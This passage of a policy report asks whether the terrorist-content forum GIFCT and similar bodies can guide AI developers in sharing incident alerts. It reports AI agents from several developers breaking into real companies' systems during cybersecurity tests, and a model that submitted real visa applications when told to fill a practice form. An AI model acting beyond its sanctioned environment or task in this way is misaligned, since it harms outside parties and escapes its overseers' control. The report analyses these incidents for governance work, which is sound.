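### What companies share elsewhere

Developers also publish some of what they learn. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists two reports that Anthropic published in March and August 2025 about people misusing Claude, how the company detected them and what it did in response. Anthropic also publishes how many accounts it bans and how many police requests it receives. Public reports can reach small developers that don't belong to any forum, but attackers can read them too, so companies have reason to leave out the details that would most help another company's investigators.

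Another channel covers flaws in ordinary software. Under its Glasswing programme, Anthropic lets firms including Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple improve their defences with Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that is very good at finding such flaws. In May 2026 Anthropic began telling these partners that they could generally share their findings, tools and code with others, according to The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). Companies outside the programme benefit only if a partner chooses to share with them.

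On 2 December 2025, OpenAI joined the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), a nonprofit that brings together governments, police, telephone companies and technology firms. GASA's *OpenAI Joins the Global Anti-Scam Alliance as Foundation Member* says the company will contribute to research, an advisory board and cross-industry work. The announcement mentions sharing "insights" but does not commit OpenAI to supplying data about particular scammers. OpenAI has not joined GIFCT, but its GASA membership shows that it is willing to join a body that deals with misuse by individuals.

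### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old shot dead eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. The victims were her mother and half-brother, five students and an educator, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. The next day GIFCT issued an Incident Advisory, which let it warn members but did not allow them to share hashes.

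In June 2025, about eight months before the attack, OpenAI's detection systems flagged one of the attacker's ChatGPT accounts, and the company banned it for misuse in "furtherance of violent activities", as 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* reported. The Canadian law clinic CIPPIC says the flagged conversations described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI considered telling the police but decided the activity did not meet its threshold for doing so.

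OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack, the force confirmed (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026). The attacker had got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police announced her name, according to The Canadian Press (2026). OpenAI then gave the police information about that account as well. CIPPIC refers to "various accounts", so there may have been more than two.

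OpenAI responded in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reported that the company's main commitments were to get better at catching banned users who return, strengthen its rules on when to contact the police, and set up a direct point of contact with Canadian police. The company also said changes it had already made would have sent the attacker's messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026).

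This last statement is hard to check without seeing both the messages and the new rules. It is also unclear what the police could have done in June 2025 with conversations that OpenAI did not consider an immediate threat. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", the German broadcaster DW reported.

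These commitments all concern OpenAI and the police, so none would lead OpenAI to warn another company about a banned user, although the attacker had used other services. Roblox, a gaming platform, banned an account associated with her after she allegedly used it in a game that simulated a shooting, according to RED FM's *OpenAI banned Tumbler Ridge shooting suspect’s account prior to attack* (2026). If Roblox banned the account before the attack, each company had a warning sign that it could not connect to the other's. If the ban came afterwards, Roblox had no earlier ban to report to OpenAI, but a warning from OpenAI might still have led it to look at her account.

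Membership of GIFCT would probably not have changed much for OpenAI. GIFCT's incident response starts after an attack, and its category for attackers who leave an online trail but no footage did not exist when OpenAI banned the first account. GIFCT still lists Tumbler Ridge as an Incident Advisory, although later news about the attacker's accounts seems to fit the newer category. At most, an alert from GIFCT might have helped OpenAI find the second account a little sooner.

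A system for warning other companies in advance would have to account for the many people who say violent things but never harm anyone. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot company bans 5,000 accounts a year over violent conversations, and five of those users later attack somebody. If the company warns its rivals about everyone it bans, it puts 4,995 harmless people under suspicion on other services. If it shares only the 50 most alarming cases, and those include three of the five attackers, it puts 47 harmless people under suspicion and gives no warning about two of the attackers.

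The company faces the same choice when it reports people to the police. People can at least challenge police action in court, but they might never learn of a private warning.

### AI agents that entered outside systems

In the summer of 2026, AI developers had to deal with failures of their own systems when several AI agents reached real targets during tests of whether they could break into computers. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by browsing the web and running programs. Developers are supposed to run these tests in closed environments that contain only imitation targets.

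OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a security evaluation in July. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the open internet from cybersecurity tests. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported on 5 August that models from both companies had attacked "real people and organizations" in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Later that month, CNN reported a similar case at Meta in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). In September, The Indian Express described one at Google in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

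At least one of these incidents began with a simple human mistake. Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, invented a company name for an exercise without realising that it matched a real web address. In a small fraction of runs, models considered attacking the real site, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Other companies could easily make the same mistake, so this lesson is easy to share and immediately useful. Irregular had worked with others on their disclosures before publishing its own account, which is a sign of some coordination.

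OpenAI's disclosure of an incident prompted others to check their own records. Developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). This is good evidence that telling rivals about a failure can help them find their own. But these firms learned of the incident through public disclosure, and a private alert might have reached them sooner.

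Governments did not provide that alert either. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of the incidents from companies, their victims, independent researchers and government testers. California officials said the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified European Union authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. The investigations that followed some incidents were voluntary and limited, although GovAI says they produced concrete lessons.

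### Separate responses and a plan for a joint body

The companies' first responses were mostly separate. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models twice between July and late September. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic were each examining past behaviour with help from outside researchers, and their cases numbered in the tens of thousands, according to an Axios report cited in *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026). In early October, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* described a plan to let outside experts help investigate dangerous behaviour, though the companies would still control what the experts could see.

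In August, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group led by the chip company Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, through which companies would share information about threats from AI agents (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). At the end of the month, more than a hundred companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed an open letter calling for businesses and governments to defend themselves together against AI-related cyber threats (Slashdot, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, and 100 Other Companies Call For Action*). Signing a letter is easy, so the number of signatories is little indication of what they will do.

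The most ambitious plan is for a new standards body, which OpenAI said on 15 September it was working on with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the companies had already been cooperating for several weeks (Kitson, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, 2026). The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. However, the companies had first wanted federal oversight (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

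The fullest account of the plan comes from Li Jia (李佳), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which summarises reporting by the technology news site The Information. The new body would:

- support testing by outsiders before a company releases a model;
- write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents;
- turn the companies' existing voluntary promises into specific practices;
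- set qualifications for independent auditors.

The planners had not decided whether the body would also test models itself, as a centre in the US Department of Commerce already does. In September the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. No launch had become public by early December.

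The incidents probably sped up this plan rather than started it. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局*, traces the idea to a proposal that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, made on 14 July, before most of the disclosures. Politics mattered too. Li reports that the White House had considered a joint public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly objected. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

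By early December, the incidents had led to separate investigations and a plan for common standards, but no known joint protocol for alerting rivals during an incident. Reporting rules alone would not fill that gap, because a report can arrive weeks after the event and still comply, whereas GIFCT's crisis procedures are meant to reach other companies within hours. Members of the Frontier Model Forum could share such warnings under its agreement, because it covers autonomous behaviour by models and lets them use what they learn to prepare for incidents. But the forum's 2026 brief treats responding to an incident as mainly the job of the developer concerned, and the forum has not said whether members used the agreement that summer.

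The new body may also leave out companies whose agents could cause the same problems. Li reports that Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, are not expected to be in the first round of assessments. The body's standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the three founders' rules could hinder competitors. Matias and Zhang point to a different weakness in concentrating on the largest developers. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm (a program that spreads from one device to another) that adapted its strategy as it went. No company would have been monitoring those models, so there might have been nobody to send the first warning.

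## Judging how far the precedent carries over to AI

GIFCT is an obvious precedent for a system for AI developers to alert one another to incidents. It may be a weaker precedent for more demanding steps, such as jointly delaying the release of a dangerous model, because membership has never required a platform to hold back its own product.

### Who has compared them

Several people have suggested that AI companies could learn from GIFCT or the Christchurch Call, but none calls GIFCT the software industry's closest precedent for costly safety work. *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (Vykhrest, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. Vykhrest, who once worked on safety at TikTok, uses GIFCT to show how slowly companies learn to cooperate, since ISIS had been posting material for years before the companies had a formal way to share intelligence about it. AI is spreading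 faster than social media did, so its developers have less time. Vykhrest also points out that social media amplified what users posted, while AI systems produce material and take actions themselves, which weakens the comparison.

*Fighting Terror with Tech* (Fink and Saltman, 2025), written by GIFCT's own directors, offers the forum as a case study that may help others tackling online harms across several services. Jacinda Ardern went further on behalf of the Christchurch Call. In an article reposted by The Living Library, she suggested that the most useful thing the Call could add to the debate on governing AI was "the model itself", meaning its way of bringing companies, officials and others together. OpenAI and Anthropic had joined the Call by November 2023, according to Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content* (2023), but they promised to suppress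 terrorist content, not to limit their AI models.

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) look outside software to aviation and nuclear power, where they regard industry consortia as key to improving safety. Airlines and nuclear operators run the machines that can cause harm, much as AI developers run their models, whereas GIFCT's members mostly deal with files that users upload.

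### Six conditions

| Condition | Platforms and GIFCT | AI developers | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visible event that several companies share | Copies of the Christchurch video spread across members' services | Agents from several developers entered outside systems in 2026 | Largely |
| Harm that crosses companies | A removed video reappears elsewhere | Banned users and some jailbreaks move between services, but many failures stay with one developer | Partly |
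| Something to share without trade secrets | The hash of a removed file | Jailbreaks and incident details, but less easily test results | Partly |
| Agreement on what is bad | The UN list, then narrow additions | Strong on weapons, weak on when a model is too dangerous to release | Partly |
| Low cost of joining | Small dues and few duties | Low for warnings, high for delays | For warnings only |
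| Room under competition law | Each company decides what to remove | Probably enough for warnings, doubtful for joint delays | For warnings only |

Like the Christchurch attack, the break-ins by AI agents embarrassed several rivals within a few weeks. But anyone could see copies of the attack video, whereas the break-ins stayed hidden until somebody disclosed them. According to a Just Security commentary on xAI's chatbot Grok, developers have no standard protocol for reporting serious incidents, so problems often stay inside one company until they become public scandals.

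The clearest case of harm moving between AI companies is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed in 2026 that Chinese developers had distilled their models on a large scale, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Companies could usefully pool information such as suspicious accounts, network addresses and hashed prompts, which closely resemble GIFCT's hashes. However, fighting distillation also protects the companies' sales, so it is weak evidence that they would accept losses for public safety.

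If one developer's AI agent breaks into somebody else's computers, rival developers can only check whether their own agents are likely to do the same. They cannot limit the damage by searching their own services for copies, as platforms can with a video.

The material developers share is also riskier to handle than a hash. An attacker gains little from a leaked hash but can use a leaked jailbreak immediately. Sharing test results raises commercial problems too, because rivals can learn from a high score what a developer's next model can do. Developers could reduce that problem by sharing the test and reporting only whether a model passed.

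Platforms could take their first definition of terrorist content from the UN's list. AI developers have no equivalent, though a bill introduced in the US Congress on 23 July 2026 contains a similar list of six kinds of AI security risk on which companies could work together. These include helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, serious threats to critical infrastructure, and a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or switch off an AI system. But naming a danger is easier than deciding when a model is dangerous enough to act on. Two developers can agree that no model should help build a biological weapon and still disagree about whether a particular score on a biology test justifies a delay.

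Joining GIFCT is cheap, and joining an exchange of warnings among AI developers could be too, but such arrangements depend on their largest contributors. Tech Policy Press' *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate* warns that GIFCT's database could deteriorate if big platforms cut their safety staff and share fewer hashes. An exchange among AI developers would similarly depend on the few companies with the most advanced models, which are likely to discover most of the new problems.

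### Holding back one's own product

Platforms restricted their livestreaming services after Christchurch, but each company designed its own limits and could keep them mild enough not to drive many users to a rival. GIFCT never asked its members to jointly withdraw livestreaming.

AI developers have held back products too, sometimes at a greater loss. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model only to selected partners, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. These decisions show that a developer will sometimes accept a loss, but neither company acted jointly with a rival. Acting alone can also be futile, because if a competitor releases a model with the same dangerous ability, people who want to misuse it can use that model instead.

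A hypothetical example shows why joint delay is harder to sustain than hash sharing. Two developers each have a new model ready, and a month of extra testing would make both safe. If both wait, each loses $50 million in sales. If only one waits, it loses $200 million as customers switch, and its rival gains $150 million. Each model released without the extra testing also costs both companies an expected $40 million, because an accident would bring lawsuits and damage trust in the whole industry.

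| One developer's result, in millions of dollars | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | −50 | −240 |
| It releases | +110 | −80 |

Whatever its rival does, a developer does better by releasing its model than by waiting. Both therefore release and lose $80 million each, when they would have lost only $50 million each if both had waited. A developer that breaks a promise to wait while its rival keeps it gains $110 million instead of losing $50 million, so the promise would hold only if breaking it cost more than $160 million. Hash sharing does not need such a penalty, because a company gains almost nothing by leaving GIFCT.

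The developers would also have to check whether their rivals were really waiting. A platform can search a competitor's public pages for an attack video, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether a laboratory has stopped training a model. According to Lawfare, a site that covers law and national security, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so "in a verifiable manner", but it did not promise to pause alone.

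Governments could impose the penalty that a voluntary forum lacks. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Under such a rule, a company waiting for its test results would know that its rivals had to wait too.

Developers could begin by sharing information rather than with delays, and none of them would have to give up a product to do so. They could share patterns of misuse, such as a sequence of harmless-looking questions that together lead to a weapon design, so that each company could adjust its own monitoring. They could also share tests. If one developer found that its model could guide a beginner through a dangerous laboratory procedure, a rival with a slightly less capable model could add safeguards before its next release.

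These replies also partly address the problem of novelty. A hash finds copies of a known file, while a warning about one jailbreak can help a developer train its model against similar tricks. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early-warning system, would have developers publish approximate thresholds for abilities worth reporting, so that a warning could come before any harm. That goes beyond GIFCT, whose procedures start after an attack. But somebody still has to think of the right test, so developers would have no test for a danger that nobody has imagined.

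### What competition law allows

Under competition law, some agreements between rivals are illegal in themselves, whatever their benefits. These can include agreements to restrict output, meaning how much the companies make or sell. Courts judge many others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Sharing hashes is relatively safe because each platform still decides what to remove. An agreement among AI developers to postpone their models is much closer to restricting output.

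Lawyers' caution has already limited what AI companies discuss, according to Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum. He testified that the forum's members had to be "fairly conservative" even in discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's article also notes that in late 2024 the US government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. Companies can ask officials for an opinion on a planned agreement, but the answer often takes months, which is too slow during an incident.

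In September 2026, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* reported on a lawsuit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. The accusation does not show that any agreement existed, but it gives a company's lawyers a reason to be nervous about public talk of joint slowdowns.

The July bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would protect both information sharing and coordinated delays aimed at the six listed risks. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only for that purpose. It would also have to notify the Department of Justice before joining a delay, and the department could ask a court to stop conduct that broke competition law. The Just Security article presents these safeguards as strong, but it was written by people who developed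 an earlier version of the proposal and advised the bill's sponsors. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported a separate attempt to get an exemption through Congress.

Opponents suspect that the companies want protection from competition more than safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned whether the companies were sincere in asking for regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep newcomers out, according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

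Their suspicion has some basis in history. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of competition-law experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, one respondent said that industries had often set anticompetitive standards under the guise of safety. Another cited the case of the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap work would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978.

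Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption, although many thought official guidance would help. Miller similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. But the best argument for legislation is that guidance from federal agencies would not stop private plaintiffs or state claims.

The two sides are closer on warnings than on delays. Existing law probably allows developers to tell one another about a dangerous flaw, provided each then decides separately what to do. An agreement to delay releasing models carries a real legal risk, and GIFCT's experience doesn't help here because the forum never tried anything similar.

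### Child-abuse images, Lantern and cybersecurity

GIFCT is not the only case in which software companies have pooled safety information.

| Condition | Child-abuse image hashing | Lantern | Cybersecurity sharing centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible shared event | Not needed, because the abuse is constant | Not needed, for the same reason | Frequent attacks |
| Harm that crosses companies | Copies move between services | Offenders move between services | One flaw or attacker can affect many companies |
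| What companies share | Hashes | Accounts, web addresses and signs of suspicious behaviour | Vulnerabilities and signs of attack |
| Agreement on what is bad | Very strong | Very strong | Strong |
| Cost of taking part | Mainly matching software | Staff to investigate each lead | Staff to investigate and repair systems |
| Competition law | Little obstacle | Little obstacle | An early obstacle, which Congress addressed |

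Child-abuse image hashing is the closest of the three to GIFCT's database, but it has a firmer foundation. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, had 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025, and 54 of its members subscribed to the list, according to IWF's *All-time hash data*. Its own assessors look at every image and video before adding a hash. They can also label material that meets an Interpol baseline, which covers images illegal in all 196 of Interpol's member countries. GIFCT relies on competing companies for those judgements and has no comparable legal definition of terrorism.

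Child-abuse hashing shows how well sharing can work when the law has already settled what is bad and an independent body checks the entries. Few AI dangers meet both conditions, so the example is a poor guide to disputed questions about AI.

Lantern is a better precedent for dealing with people who misuse several AI services. The Tech Coalition, an association of companies working against child sexual abuse online, launched it in 2023. When a participant acts against an offender, it can share a signal, such as an account name, a web address or a pattern of behaviour. Other participants then investigate whether the offender uses their services too and, like GIFCT's members, decide for themselves what to do.

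Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report* gives these figures for the year:

- 31 companies took part, including three financial institutions, and 23 of the 31 met the programme's standard for active engagement;
- participants shared nearly a million signals;
- the signals contributed to action against 31,504 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content.

Unlike GIFCT, the coalition publishes how often shared information contributed to action. The results are less encouraging than the growth in signals suggests. There were about 77,000 actions in 2025, or roughly eight per hundred signals. Since its launch, Lantern has produced more than two million signals and 350,000 actions, which implies about 27 actions per hundred signals in earlier years. One batch of links or a change in counting could explain the fall, and companies may still act on signals from 2025. The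 figures also leave out how many accounts companies closed by mistake.

Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025* describes a case in which Meta shared signals from a police investigation into a child-abuse network. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used them to find 18 linked accounts, and Microsoft acted against several Xbox accounts. Neither company needed a copy of a file that Meta had removed. A chatbot company could share an account signal in much the same way after banning someone who had planned violence.

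AI developers already belong to the Tech Coalition. An OpenAI investigator sits on its board, and Nvidia and the image-generator company Stability AI joined in 2025. Its members have written templates for reporting AI-generated abuse images, including those that a developer's own testers produce by accident. The coalition has also announced plans to use Lantern to share information for safety evaluations of generative AI. These are better examples of working cooperation among AI developers than anything GIFCT has done with them so far. But they concern illegal material, which companies have little reason to keep on their services.

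Cybersecurity is the closest match for flaws in models and for agents that misbehave. Companies in many industries exchange warnings through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). A warning describes a weakness or an attacker's method, so the recipient can look for the same problem in its own systems. A warning about a jailbreak has more in common with these warnings than with a hash. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes threat intelligence as more mature in cybersecurity than in AI.

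Cybersecurity also offers a legal model. In April 2014 American officials declared that competition law should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing of cyber threats. Companies remained uncertain, so Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015, which stated that such sharing did not violate competition law. The Act came 20 months after the officials' statement, which is a long time given how fast AI develops.

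The US government's AI Action Plan proposed an AI-ISAC, mainly for critical industries that use AI. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on hidden tampering with models, recommends including developers and data centre operators so that each can learn from attacks on the others. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also recommends that companies share near misses, which they now tend to study alone.

GIFCT is therefore a close precedent for rapid alerts, but Lantern is closer for tracing a user across services, and the cybersecurity centres are closer for repairing shared weaknesses. None of the four precedents has made rivals postpone profitable products together, which is the costliest kind of safety practice.

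### Adapting GIFCT's alert for AI developers

In GZERO Media's *Hearing the Christchurch Call*, Microsoft president Brad Smith compared the crisis protocol to having companies and governments "on call like doctors". A similar arrangement for AI could closely follow GIFCT's steps.

| Step | GIFCT | Version for AI developers | Where it would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the event | Staff watch the news and hear from members and police | Developers, testers and victims report to a small neutral staff | The developer misses the event or keeps quiet |
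| Decide whether to activate | An attacker has produced material about the attack | A model has entered an outside system or shown a listed dangerous ability, and other models might do the same | Developers disagree about an ambiguous test |
| Share what others need | Hashes | A software flaw, a pattern to look for in records, or a jailbreak | The behaviour has no recognisable pattern |
| Act | Each company applies its own rules to matches | Each company searches its records and decides whether to pause anything | A pause would cost a lot of revenue |
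| Tell governments | GIFCT notifies officials | The staff notify officials at the same time as members | Fear of penalties discourages reports |
| Close and review | Members see less of the material | Members have finished their searches and repairs | Copies of a model remain beyond anyone's control |

Suppose a developer discovers at 9 a.m. that a test agent has escaped through a flaw in widely used testing software and entered a small firm's website. The developer stops the test and warns the firm. By 10 a.m. it has told the alert staff which software is at fault and what the escape looks like in its records. The staff activate the protocol and notify the other members and the government by 11 a.m. That afternoon, a second developer finds the same pattern in its own records from the previous week.

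Each member then pauses tests that use the faulty software until it has installed a fix. Once every member has finished, the staff close the alert and hold a debrief. The protocol works well here because the problem has a recognisable sign that reveals no trade secrets, and pausing certain tests for a few days causes little disruption. The staff never ask members to agree on a common pause, which also reduces the legal risk.

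Noticing the event would often be the slowest step, as it was at Halle, and an AI incident can go unnoticed for far longer than an attack video. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic had told to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. Anthropic disclosed this in October. An alert system could not have helped until someone at Anthropic noticed what the model was doing.

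A developer might also notice a threat and choose not to report it. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the safety framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, at 25 per cent for sharing information with other companies and governments. The framework stated only that xAI "may" notify the police of an imminent threat. A company can withhold a report without breaking a voluntary rule worded this way.

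Deadlines would help, but they need to suit their purpose. The Shared AI Findings Exchange that Nvidia's alliance proposed would expect members to notify customers within 72 hours, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That may be reasonable for a full report, but it is too slow to warn a rival whose agents are running the same faulty test. A one-paragraph alert could go out within an hour or two, with details to follow.

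Governments could make reporting compulsory, which could discourage companies from warning one another. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and began designing a process for this, Hoefer reports. Microsoft's paper proposes keeping three things separate: compulsory reports of defined serious incidents, joint work to contain them, and protected sharing of near misses and early signs. Under that division, a company would have to report the case of the agent that entered the website, but could tell other developers in confidence about a test in which an agent only looked for a way out.

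The protocol would fail in a harder version of this example. Suppose the fault lies in a model that millions of customers already use, and the only reliable remedy is to withdraw it for two months. The alert would still reach every developer by 11 a.m. But a developer that withdrew its model would lose revenue each day while its rivals gained customers, and any rival whose model had the same fault would have a reason to interpret its test results generously. The alert staff could warn members but could not make them act. If one of the faulty models were open, its developer could not withdraw the copies people already had.
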